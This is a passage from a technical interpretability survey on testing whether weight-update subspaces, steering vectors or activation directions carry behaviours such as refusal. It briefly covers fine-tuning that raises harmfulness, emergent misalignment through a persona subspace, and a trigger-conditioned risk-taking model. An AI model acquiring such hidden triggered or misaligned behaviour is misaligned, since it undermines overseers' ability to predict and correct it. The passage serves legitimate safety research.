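4. Measure the behaviour in all four, along with an unrelated ability such as arithmetic.
5. Repeat the test with control subspaces.

Keeping only the inside part tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour. Removing it, and so keeping only the outside part, tests whether it is necessary. Neither answer implies the other:

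| Inside part alone produces the behaviour | Removing the inside part abolishes it | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The inside part causes the behaviour almost by itself |
| Yes | No | Either part can produce the behaviour |
| No | Yes | The behaviour needs both parts |
| No | No | The outside part causes the behaviour |

Real results usually fall between yes and no, so it helps to report what share of fine-tuning's effect each part reproduces.

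The controls matter because any smaller update will tend to have a smaller effect. Suppose that a 16-dimensional basis in a stream 4,096 wide holds 5% of an update's energy. A random subspace can match this basis in several ways:

| Control | How to build it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rank | Project onto a random subspace with the same number of dimensions | 16 dimensions, which keep about 0.4% of the energy |
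| Equal energy | Enlarge the random subspace until it keeps as much energy | About 205 dimensions |
| Equal update size, random directions | Scale up the part inside the equal-rank subspace | Multiply by about 3.6 |
| Equal update size, all directions | Shrink the whole update evenly | Multiply by about 0.22 |

If the interpretable basis beats only the equal-rank control, size alone could explain the difference, since the interpretable part is 3.6 times as long as the control's. Beating the evenly shrunk update is stronger evidence that the choice of directions matters. The corresponding control for removal multiplies the whole update by √0.95, which shrinks it by about 2.5%.

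A random matrix with the same norm as the update is a poor control, because it can damage the model so badly that beating it reveals little about which directions matter. Altaf added one to each attention and MLP matrix of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the model's real post-training update. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. It was still only 5.8% when the random matrices had exactly the real update's singular values, while the real update produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%.

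### The same energy with unequal effects

Ponkshe and colleagues ran the most extensive of these tests on language models. Their candidate safety subspace contained no more of a new fine-tuning update's energy than random subspaces of the same dimension. They then tested whether the part of the update inside the subspace affected behaviour more than expected from its energy.

They fine-tuned five aligned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, with one to seven billion parameters, once on 20,000 maths problems and once on 4,000 harmful answers. They projected each update onto the top singular directions of the difference between the aligned model and its base, then added the result back to the aligned model. For comparison, they did the same with the two controls used before, random singular directions and a random matrix. They measured maths ability with GSM8K and had another model rate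 the harmfulness of answers to dangerous requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

The table shows the share of fine-tuning's effect that remained when the number of directions was half of each matrix's smaller dimension. The shares were calculated for this report from the published scores.

| Model | Maths gain: top | Random singular | Random | Rise in harmfulness: top | Random singular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
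| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 43% | 69% | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 27% | 49% | 22% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 14% | 44% | 28% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 39% | 56% | 45% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 50% | 52% | 21% | 25% |

The top directions preserved more of the effect in every model, for both kinds of training. The gap was sometimes large. With half as many directions as in the table, the top ones preserved 36% of the rise in Llama 2 7B's harmfulness, against 10% for either control. This difference had not shown up in projection energy. The experiment matched both size and rank, so neither can explain it.

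One possible reason is that updates along the top directions shift activations more for the same weight energy. Another is that later layers respond more strongly to changes along those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues describe the top directions as directions of general sensitivity, but they did not measure the activation shifts, so their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

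The same directions also helped with maths, so the effect was not specific to safety. The paper makes the stronger claim that they amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally, but by the shares in the table, their advantage over the controls was at least twice as large for harmfulness in three of the five models. This comparison is rough because the maths gains were small, the published accuracies have only two decimals, and the harmfulness rating from 1 to 5 is not on the same scale as accuracy. Repeated training runs would be needed to tell whether the difference is real.

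At the highest setting, keeping the top 99% of the available directions should nearly reproduce the fine-tuned model, but it gave only 65 to 84% of the rise in harmfulness. This may be because an MLP's gate and up matrices have several times as many output dimensions as input dimensions, and the rule counts directions as a share of the smaller number. If the researchers applied this rule as written, "99%" left out most of the output space of those matrices. The three kinds of subspace can still be compared with one another, but the fractions are not shares of the whole space. Any projection test can be checked by setting P to the identity and confirming that the code returns the fine-tuned model.

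### Removing the candidate safety directions

For the removal test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers. If harm had its own directions, removing them should make the model safer without greatly reducing its maths ability. They report that harmfulness and maths ability fell together. Removing the top directions reduced maths ability faster than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

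This result is based on the paper's graphs. The accompanying tables are labelled as the keeping test, and their scores rise with the number of directions, as expected when directions are kept, so the tables can't be used to confirm how removal compared with its controls.

Several checks make a general collapse of the model unlikely. On two Qwen models, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about a percentage point across all projections. The models refused only 3 to 6% of harmless requests, so they had not become safer by refusing everything. Projecting ten layers of the smallest Qwen model one at a time revealed no layer where safety and maths changed independently of each other. The results also held for a Llama model whose safety training used direct preference optimisation.

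The researchers then looked for a safety subspace elsewhere by measuring the overlap between pairs of updates. They expected the alignment and harmful updates to overlap the most, since both affect safety. That pair did not have the highest overlap in any layer of any model. When they replaced the alignment update with one from safety training alone, it overlapped more with the useful update than with the harmful one.

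That evidence is weaker than the evidence from the projection tests. The useful and harmful runs started from the same model with the same settings, and Altaf's controls, described earlier, show that unrelated fine-tuning runs can overlap well above chance. The researchers also reversed the sign of the alignment update to make it point toward harm, but subspace overlap does not depend on sign, so the reversal could not affect the result.

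A final comparison measured the overlap between activations on maths prompts and on two sets of harmful prompts. The harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. But a single refusal direction would barely affect this score if the prompts shared many other directions. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a single direction can control refusal in a given model. They object to the stronger assumption, which several proposed defences rely on, that a stable subspace encodes only safety.

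### Training without most of the gradient

Research on how networks learn shows an even larger mismatch between energy and effect. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, where the loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. In classifiers, a few eigenvalues, about as many as there are classes, are much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the directions perpendicular to it form the bulk subspace.

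*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the dominant subspace, which changes slowly. The paper suggested that learning might happen in that subspace. If so, training could work using only a small fraction of the directions in weight space.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by projection. They trained three small networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Two of the networks were trained on images and the third, a transformer, on film reviews. They tracked the length of the gradient's dominant part as a fraction of the length of the whole gradient. Once a running average of this fraction passed 0.95 (about 90% of the squared length), they switched to one of two modified versions of SGD.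 One kept only the dominant part of each step, and the other kept only the bulk part. They recomputed the dominant subspace at each step.

The loss stopped falling when each update kept only the dominant part, but it fell as fast as before with only the bulk part, even though this discarded most of each step. Both networks still had room to improve at the switch, when the image network trained on CIFAR-10 classified about 53% of its training examples correctly and the transformer about 69%.

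The alignment came from the randomness of the batches. When Song and colleagues switched to the gradient over the full training set, with a small learning rate, the share of the gradient in the dominant subspace fell quickly to nearly zero. It returned to nearly one when they switched back. The two methods followed similar paths through weight space, so this share could change from almost none to almost all with little change in what the network learned.

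They reproduced the effect with only two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = ½(1000x² + y²).

Each step of SGD uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random, so the average is L. Training starts at x = y = 1 with a learning rate of 0.0001.

1. The loss is steep along x, so each step shrinks x by 10%. It is shallow along y, which shrinks by only 0.01%. After the first few dozen steps, lasting progress depends on y.
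2. With the full gradient, x goes to zero and the gradient points along y.
3. With random batches, the xy term keeps pushing x away from zero. Working through the update rule gives a typical x of about 2.3% of y.
4. The gradient along x is 1000x, or about 23y, while along y it is just y. More than 99% of the gradient's squared length is therefore along x.
5. If you keep only the x part, y stops changing and the loss levels off. If you keep only the y part, y continues to shrink.

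The large component along x mostly corrects errors that previous random steps introduced. It is large because the loss is steep along x, and it achieves little because the next batch introduces a new error.

### What the dominant part does

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out when this happens for any quadratic loss. Let λ be the curvature along an eigenvector, c the distance from the minimum along it, and κ² the variance of the gradient noise. A step confined to a subspace lowers the expected loss only if the learning rate is below

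2Σλ²c² / (Σλ³c² + Σλκ²),

where the sums run over the directions in that subspace. The numerator reflects the gain from moving downhill. The denominator reflects overshooting and noise, both of which cost more where the loss is steep.

In the two-weight example, once x has settled into its random fluctuations, the learning-rate limit is 0.0001 for x and about 0.32 for y. The learning rate is 0.0001, which equals the limit for x, so steps along x make no progress on average. It is far below the limit for y. At a learning rate between the two limits, a dominant step (along x) raises the expected loss and a bulk step (along y) lowers it.

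Deng and colleagues proved that such a gap between the limits exists unless the gradient's alignment with the dominant subspace exceeds a critical value, which approaches 1 as the difference in curvature grows. Their explanation applies before the loss gets close to its minimum. The result covers quadratic losses, with simulations in 500 dimensions. The theory also assumes that the dominant subspace takes up a fixed share of all dimensions, whereas in the networks that Song and colleagues trained, it had at most ten dimensions.

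Other work supports the basic finding. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026), four copies of a network train separately for five steps before their weights are averaged. Keeping only the dominant part of the averaged step stalled training, while keeping only the bulk part let it continue almost normally. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two parts separately instead of removing either. Scaling the bulk part markedly changed training speed. Scaling the dominant part hardly affected speed, but shrinking it made training smoother.

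The dominant part of the update may be necessary for stability in some conditions, even though it does little to reduce the loss later in training. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used bulk-only training from the first step. This training often matched ordinary SGD in accuracy, but it frequently diverged at larger learning rates.

It also affects where in weight space training ends up. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, argue that noise along the sharpest direction strengthens a force that reduces curvature, which would explain why smaller batches lead to flatter regions of the loss. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* derives a correction for this effect, and adding it to training on the full dataset made the curvature evolve more as it does under SGD. A projection test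 that measured only the loss would not detect this effect. *DOME* (2025), more practically, treats the dominant subspace as a nuisance whose influence training can reduce.

### What carries over to activation directions

The dominant subspace is defined by the loss. Its vectors have one entry for every weight in the network, while a refusal direction has one entry for every dimension of the residual stream. So these experiments don't show whether the part of an update along a refusal direction is important. They also project each step during training, so later steps can respond to what the projection removed, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues project a finished update once.

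A component can hold most of an update's energy but contribute little to the behaviour, while another with a tenth of the energy accounts for most of the behaviour. Also, if noise accumulates along certain output directions during fine-tuning, the final update may have high projection energy along them even though the model learned nothing there.

The size of the mismatch may not be the same in language models. Developers usually fine-tune them with AdamW or the closely related Adam, whose steps do not simply follow the gradient. Song and colleagues found that Adam's steps no longer align with the dominant subspace. They measured how far each optimiser moved along each part of the gradient, relative to that part's length. For Adam on the small transformer, this effective learning rate was 2.66 in the bulk and 0.0004 in the dominant subspace. For plain gradient descent, it was 0.01 in both.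 Movement in the bulk still reduced the loss, but each part's share of the update's energy was closer to its share of the effect.

### Choosing directions or just shrinking the update

Altaf's editing experiments show why a control for update size is necessary. An earlier method, Timber, keeps the strongest singular directions of a post-training update and shrinks the others, on the theory that the weak directions do harm. It sets the cutoff by the entropy effective rank. On Qwen3-0.6B, this cutoff leaves 83% of the directions unchanged, and those directions hold 98.9% of the update's energy.

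Altaf compared Timber with a second edit, which halves everything outside a much smaller set of top directions. The stable rank determines how many directions are in that set. A third edit multiplied each matrix's whole update by a single factor, 0.75 on average, to match its size after the second edit. The table gives the scores on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

| Edit | Energy left at full strength | Correct on one attempt | Correct on at least one of eight |
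|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| Timber: weak directions × 0.2 | 98.9% | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| Timber: weak directions × 0.5 | 98.9% | 63.1% | 85.9% |
| All but the top directions × 0.5 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 86.9% |
| Whole update × 0.75 | 0% | 65.8% | 87.8% |

Shrinking the whole update evenly gave the largest gain, 3.4 points on one attempt (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 4.5). The improvement to 86.9% on eight attempts is therefore better explained by the update having been too large for this task than by the weak directions being harmful.

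The advantage did not extend to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Larger versions of both the selective and the even edit lowered average accuracy by 3 to 5 points, although the intervals just included zero. Timber's edits changed accuracy by less than a point. The best size for an update depends on the task, so a projection test needs to repeat its size control for each behaviour it measures.

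The effect also depends on how much the update is shrunk. On the first 300 GSM8K problems, the model scored 4.2 points lower with everything outside the stable-rank cutoff deleted than with no edit, and 5.3 points lower than with that part halved. Testing only full removal would not have shown that halving did no harm, and testing several strengths takes little extra work.

Rounding can erase small edits. When Altaf shrank the whole update by as little as Timber does, storing the result in bfloat16 lost 88% of the change. The edited weights should stay in a 32-bit format until after the test, because otherwise the result may reflect the rounding rather than the edit.

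### Training inside an interpretable subspace

Projection after training tests whether an existing update still works when restricted to the subspace. Another test is whether training can produce the behaviour when the update is confined to the subspace from the start. With LoRA, this is easy to do by replacing B with the interpretable basis Q, freezing Q, and training only A. The update is then QA, whose projection energy is 100% by construction. If the model learns the behaviour, the subspace is sufficient for it.

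Wang, Ma and colleagues came close to this design. Their method, introduced earlier, starts B from the directions of safety-related autoencoder features, scaled by 0.1. After training on examples of safe answers, the share of safe responses was:

| Model | Ordinary LoRA | Full fine-tuning | B started from safety features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.6% | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.4% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
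| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% |

The improvement is large, but it doesn't establish that the safety directions were sufficient. Training could still change B, so the final update may have left the subspace. An optional loss term penalises activations outside the subspace but doesn't confine the update to the subspace. Ordinary LoRA also starts with B at zero, so the methods' starting points differ in size as well as direction. No LoRA baseline started B from random directions of the same length. Adding that baseline and projecting B onto the original subspace after training would test whether the safety directions are sufficient.

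The random control is especially important here because networks can be trained within many different small subspaces. Song and colleagues note that earlier researchers had trained networks within small random subspaces, and that one group trained an image network in 15 dimensions with no loss of accuracy. That group chose its dimensions from the path of an earlier training run. Successful training within a subspace therefore shows that a solution exists there, but not that ordinary fine-tuning uses the same solution or that another subspace of the same size would have failed.

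A failed attempt to train within a limited set of directions can be more informative when a control attempt succeeds. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) studied how a small change to a network's initial weights affects its final weights. Training amplifies the change along some directions, shrinks it along others, and leaves it nearly unchanged along most. The paper calls this last group the bulk, which is a different set from the low-curvature bulk described above. Restricted training worked with about 300 dimensions in the directions that shrink, but needed about 1,000 in the amplified directions and around 4,000 in the paper's bulk. Since all three tests varied the number of dimensions, a lack of dimensions alone can't explain why the bulk did so poorly.

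### When the parts do not add up

The outside and inside parts of an update add up exactly at the matrix's output, but their effects on behaviour may not add up, because the later layers are nonlinear. A gated MLP, for example, multiplies two values. If both values are 1 in the original model, the inside part raises the first to 3, and the outside part raises the second to 3, then the product rises from 1 to 3 with either part alone and to 9 with both. Each part alone increases the product by 2, but together they increase it by 8.

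The four models from step 3 let you measure this. If b is the score for a behaviour, the interaction is

b(both parts) − b(inside only) − b(outside only) + b(original).

The interaction here is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4, half the total effect. When the interaction is large, there is no single correct answer to how much of the behaviour the inside part caused. Keeping only the inside part raises the score by 2, while removing it from the complete update lowers the score by 6. Both numbers are worth reporting. The interaction also depends on the scale of the score. On a logarithmic scale, the effects in this example would add exactly, leaving no interaction.

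Redundancy produces the opposite error. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation is high enough along either of two directions, and safety training raised both. Removing the part of the update along one direction leaves refusal intact, so a test of necessity alone would wrongly suggest that this direction does nothing. Keeping only that part of the update would reveal its effect. If there are several candidate directions, removing them together can reveal redundancy that removing them one at a time misses.

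The inside part alone may also produce behaviour that the full update does not. If the inside part pushes the model toward refusal and the outside part pushes equally against it, the fine-tuned model refuses no more often than before, but a model with only the inside part would refuse more often. The result of a keeping test should therefore always be compared with the fully fine-tuned model.

### The dispute over subspace patching

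A similar problem arises with activations. In subspace patching, you run a model on one input and replace the part of its activation inside a subspace with the part from another input. Interpretability researchers have debated whether the subspace must hold the feature that differs between the inputs if the output changes as though the model had received the second one.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. The patch may work by activating what they call a dormant parallel pathway. A model with three activations shows how. Let a feature have value f, and let the activations and output be

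h = (f, f, 0) and output = h₁ + 2h₃.

The model uses the first activation, h₁, which tracks the feature. The second activation also tracks the feature, but no later part of the model uses it. The third could affect the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose we patch along d = (0, 1, 1)/√2, from an input with f = 1 into an input with f = 0. The activations have components 1/√2 and 0 along d, so the patch adds (0, ½, ½). The output rises from 0 to 1, exactly as if the feature had changed, even though the model never uses this direction to represent the feature. This happens because the second activation varies with f, and the patch uses that difference to change the third activation, which is normally zero but affects the output. Patching either activation alone does nothing, because the second has no effect on the output and the third is zero for both inputs.

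Makelov and colleagues argue that a change in behaviour is insufficient evidence, and they explore what else a researcher needs to show, but they do not reject subspace patching. In the example, a useful check is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patch along what remains. For d, only the third activation remains and the effect disappears, while the check changes nothing for (1, 0, 0), the direction the model uses.

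Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, and show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the practical cases that Makelov and colleagues found to how those experiments trained and evaluated their subspaces. They still credit the examples with advancing the field.

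The two sides disagree about how to classify explanations and how often illusions arise in practice. The three-activation example doesn't depend on either question, and it shows that a patch can have the right effect through a pathway the model does not normally use.

In subspace patching, a search can find whichever direction has the strongest effect, which favours unusual pathways. A weight projection is partly protected from this because it can only use a part of the update that training produced. The risk returns if the interpretable basis itself came from a search for directions that change the behaviour. Separating the two parts of an update can also send the model into states that neither the original nor the fine-tuned model reaches.

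One check is to run the partly updated model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and compare the activation shifts in later layers. If the inside part reproduces the behaviour but causes quite different shifts, it probably produces the behaviour through a different mechanism. A second check is to remove the inside part from the fine-tuned model, where the behaviour normally occurs. If removing it has no effect, and neither does removing its likely backups, then the behaviour it produced alone is weak evidence about what fine-tuning did.

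## When does low overlap show that a mechanism is absent?

Suppose a model refuses more requests after fine-tuning, but its weight update has almost no projection energy along the refusal direction. You might conclude that training ignored the model's existing refusal mechanism and built a new one. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The existing mechanism works by moving activations along a direction d.
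2. No other direction would have the same effect.
3. The comparison takes place at the layer where d matters.
4. An update that engages the mechanism must itself write along d.
5. This update barely writes along d.
6. Therefore, this update does not engage the mechanism.

The argument is valid, but a low overlap score supports only one of its premises, that the update barely writes along d. The other premises need separate evidence, and experiments on language models have found exceptions to each of them.

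### Whether d is the right direction

A behaviour with one name can have several directions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separated Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusals of harmful requests from its refusals of questions about itself. At layer 20, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.252, an angle of about 75°. Removing the component along either direction selectively reduced the corresponding kind of refusal. If an update wrote only along the second direction, 0.252², or about 6%, of its energy would lie along the first, so an analyst who treated the first as the only refusal direction would miss the other 94%.

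*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one refusal direction from the activations can change how strongly another appears in later layers, even when the two are perpendicular. The paper therefore proposes a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent only if removing either leaves the other's strength unchanged. It found several refusal directions that meet this standard, so an update with no overlap with one of them could still affect refusal through another.

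An incomplete feature dictionary causes the same problem. Suppose a mechanism uses four perpendicular directions equally, and an autoencoder has learned a feature for only one of them. An update that writes equally along all four will have a projection energy of 25% in the interpretable basis. If the autoencoder has learned none of the four, the energy will be zero. Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed can learn mostly different features, so gaps like this are likely.

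A steering vector can also be the wrong reference because steering and fine-tuning can produce different ranges of effects. A block with input x outputs x + F(x), where F is what its weights compute. Fine-tuning the block changes only F(x), while steering after the block changes the sum. Adila and colleagues prove for a linear version of this setting that neither method alone can adjust x and F(x) separately, but the two together can. The best weight update for a task therefore need not reproduce the effect of the best steering vector for it.

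### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors that write code

A 2024 experiment produced the best-known evidence against uniqueness. It used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and found more than 800 mutually perpendicular steering vectors that made the model answer in code. The method was:

1. Start with a vector of length 7 that makes the model write Python when you add it at layer 8. Record the average activation it produces at layer 16 on one prompt.
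2. Use gradient descent to find another layer-8 vector that produces nearly the same layer-16 activation.
3. After every step of gradient descent, remove any part of the new vector that lies along the original vector or any vector already found.
4. Repeat until the new vectors shrink to nothing, which happened after 1,558 of them.

Roughly the first 800 vectors made the model produce code, including on other kinds of prompts. With about the first 700, its next-token predictions were almost the same as with the original vector.

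A follow-up found that code vectors perpendicular to each other at layer 8 led to nearly collinear activations at layer 16, while random steering vectors did not. The layers in between had mapped very different inputs to almost the same output, which explains how the vectors could share an effect. But the search had optimised for exactly this match, so the match is poor evidence that the model itself uses hundreds of code directions.

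One objection is that every vector may contain a small component along a single true code direction. Perpendicular vectors can share a component. For example, if only the first coordinate affects the output, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same effect even though they are perpendicular.

The squared cosines between any one direction and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, which limits how large a component the vectors can share. If 800 perpendicular directions have equal cosines with that one direction, each cosine is at most 0.035. The new vectors had a length of about 20, so if they and the original all had the same component along a true direction, that component could be at most about 0.7. About 99% of the original vector's squared length would then be irrelevant to writing code.

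Averaging the vectors is a partial test. If a component they share produces the code, a plain average should too, because it keeps that component in full and shrinks everything else. But the average of the first 20 vectors produced an ordinary refusal, as the model did on that prompt without steering. Multiplying the average of n vectors by √n, which restores its length, brought the code back. A single direction with a simple linear effect does not explain both results. The other parts of the vectors may contribute, or the effect may depend on the total length of the added vector.

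The new vectors also had to be almost three times as long as the original. When scaled down to the original's length, some no longer produced code. So a search can find alternatives to a steering vector, but they may have much less effect at the same length.

Two other studies give a more mixed picture. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. At layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they also trained replacements that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither worked as well as the original. Wang, Engels and colleagues' codename vectors worked despite their low cosines with the obvious candidate and with one another, and in early layers the obvious candidate worked well too. The codename result is more relevant to fine-tuning because nothing in the training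 required the cosines to be low.

### Adding a vector or replacing it

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never determine a unique steering vector. Their theorem treats the effect of steering as linear, which is a reasonable approximation for small changes. If o is the model's output scores without steering and α is the steering strength, the scores with steering are approximately

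o + αJv,

where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If J sends some other vector v₀ to zero, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v + v₀ has the same effect as v. Any multiple of v₀ works equally well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. The set of vectors that J sends to zero is its null space.

The proof is correct, but all the equivalent vectors have the same component outside the null space. Two perpendicular vectors can therefore be equivalent only if at least one has half or more of its squared length in the null space. The theorem also requires J to have a null space, and J might not have one because a model has far more output tokens than activation dimensions. In that case, the argument has to rely on directions that have only a weak effect.

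Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from how little activations vary across 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, at most 199 directions can show variation, so most of a 4,096-dimensional stream would show none in any model. Directions with low variation may also still affect the output, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation and effect.

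Their experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct toward five traits, such as formality and politeness, and scored the outputs with separate classifiers. They measured differences with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

| Test | What happens to v | Difference from steering with v |
|---|---|---|
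| Add a random perpendicular vector of length one, 10 seeds | v stays | Mean d of 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen |
| Add each of 50 such vectors | v stays | Mean d between 0.08 and 0.29, depending on the trait and model |
| Repeat on familiar prompts, new topics and new genres | v stays | Mostly small, but about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts |
| Use the activations' first principal component instead of the difference of means | v goes | d of at most 0.25 in size, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 |

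The means of 0.119 and 0.131 are hardly above the average absolute d of about 0.11 that noise alone would produce between two identical conditions with 100 independent outputs each. Adding a random perpendicular vector therefore made little difference to the traits.

This result shows that most random directions have little effect on a given trait, which would be equally true if v were the only direction that worked. It does not show that a vector perpendicular to v could have the same effect as v, because v + v⊥ still contains all of v. The sum may also point in almost the same direction as v. If v is 10 units long, adding a perpendicular vector of length one gives a cosine of 0.995 with v.

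The raw output scores are evidence against the null-space explanation. For this comparison, Venkatesh and Kurapath made v⊥ as long as v. On Qwen, adding v⊥ to v then moved the scores 85 to 105% as far as v alone had moved them from the unsteered model. On Llama, the range was 54 to 84%. A vector in the null space would not have moved the scores at all. The random vectors changed the output, but mostly in ways the trait classifiers did not detect.

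The paper's ratio R is the distance between the outputs for v and v + v⊥, divided by the distance between the outputs for v and a random vector of the same length. An R below 1 doesn't by itself show that adding v⊥ is less disruptive than adding a random direction, because v is kept in the numerator but replaced in the denominator. If all three vectors had equally large and completely unrelated effects, the numerator would be one unit and the denominator √2 units, so R would be 0.71. R was about 0.7 on Qwen, which the paper treats as evidence that v⊥ is less disruptive. The lower ratios on Llama, 0.47 to 0.68, are roughly what you would expect if v had a larger effect than the random vectors.

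Replacing v with a principal component is a much better test of uniqueness. The differences were again small, even where the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions. But d compares the two steered outputs with each other, so it would also be small if neither vector did much at that strength. For sentiment on Llama, the cosine between the vectors was −0.54. If the effect were linear and v raised the sentiment score substantially, the other vector should lower it, unless the part of it orthogonal to v made up the difference. Comparing each vector with no steering, trait by trait, would show whether both worked. The small differences also don't establish that the effects are equal, because with 100 outputs per condition, the 95% interval around a d of 0.25 runs from about −0.03 to 0.53.

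The theorem is a good reason not to treat a low cosine as proof that two directions have different effects, but the experiments provide less evidence about how often unrelated directions are interchangeable. If J is available, comparing Jv with Jv′ is more informative than comparing v with v′, because it leaves out differences that don't affect the later layers' output.

### Looking at the wrong layer

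Sinii and colleagues also trained a separate vector for each layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the layer-10 vector raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 37.2%, and the layer-19 vector raised it to 38.4%. They then tracked the shift each vector caused through the rest of the model. The shift from the layer-10 vector had a cosine of 0.51 with layer 11's own vector but only 0.09 with layer 19's. An analyst who compared an early update with a direction from layer 19 could easily conclude that the two were unrelated.

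By the final layer, however, the effects had converged. The average shifts there from steering at different layers, excluding the last, had pairwise cosines of at least 0.75. Sinii and colleagues infer that vectors at different layers rely on different learned mechanisms, but those mechanisms evidently change the output in similar ways.

In one exception, low similarity did indicate a separate mechanism. The shift from the last layer's vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. That vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of the improvement, which confirmed that the mechanism was separate.

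### Engaging a direction without writing along it

The premise that an update must itself write along d is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Let z be a matrix's input before fine-tuning and Δz the change in that input caused by updates to earlier layers. The matrix's output along d changes by

dᵀΔW(z + Δz) + dᵀWΔz.

A low overlap between ΔW and d makes only the first term small. The second term can still be large if a changed input makes the original weights write more strongly along d. For example, if an MLP already writes along the refusal direction whenever it detects danger, an update earlier in the network that makes more requests look dangerous will increase refusals even though that MLP's weights haven't changed.

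Nadaf found what looks like a case of this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using the persona subspace described earlier. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's judged answers misaligned. Two interventions during training had very different results:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
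| Remove the subspace from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |

Misalignment did not develop when the persona subspace was blocked in the activations, but someone who looked only at the weights would probably have ruled that subspace out. In three published models with the same kind of misalignment, the persona component made up just 0.3% of the weight change, and subtracting it did not selectively reduce the misalignment.

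The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments trained different sets of matrices, and the random subspace matched the persona subspace in dimension but not in how much activity it carried. Removing the persona subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour the model was supposed to learn, so the intervention may have blocked more than misalignment. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to conclude from low write-side overlap alone that a mechanism is absent. The updates did concentrate in a different weight subspace, at roughly a hundred times the chance level, although Nadaf had built that subspace from the same kind of updates.

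Updates to the queries and keys also shift activations indirectly, by amounts that depend on the context. Suppose a token gives 10% of its attention to a trigger word whose value vector would contribute 10 units along a "risk" direction at full attention. If an update to the queries raises this share to 60%, the contribution rises from 1 unit to 6. The value and output matrices have not changed, so their updates have zero overlap with the risk direction.

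Wang, Engels and colleagues found preliminary evidence for this route in a model trained to take risks only when a trigger was present. Adding a single fixed vector to the last token of every prompt was enough to produce the conditional behaviour. They propose that the trigger's value vectors already pointed along a risk direction, and that the added vector made the last token attend to them. When they restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working.

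### Small contributions that add up

A model with 32 layers has 64 matrices that write to the residual stream. If fine-tuning makes each contribute 0.1 along d with the same sign, the total is 6.4. If the signs are random, the typical total is 0.1 × √64 = 0.8.

Overlap computed for one matrix at a time can miss the difference. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions and each matrix shifts it by 6.4 units in total, mostly in directions unrelated to d or to one another.

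| | Each matrix | All 64, same sign | All 64, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along d | 0.1 | 6.4 | about 0.8 |
| Total length of the shift | 6.4 | about 52 | about 51 |
| Size of the cosine with d | 0.016 | 0.12 | about 0.016 |
| Relative to the standard deviation by chance | 1 | 8 | about 1 |

No single matrix stands out from chance, but the matrices' combined effect is eight standard deviations above it. Averaging the projection energies would not reveal this, because squaring removes the signs. Detecting it requires measuring each matrix's average signed shift along d on real inputs and adding the shifts before squaring.

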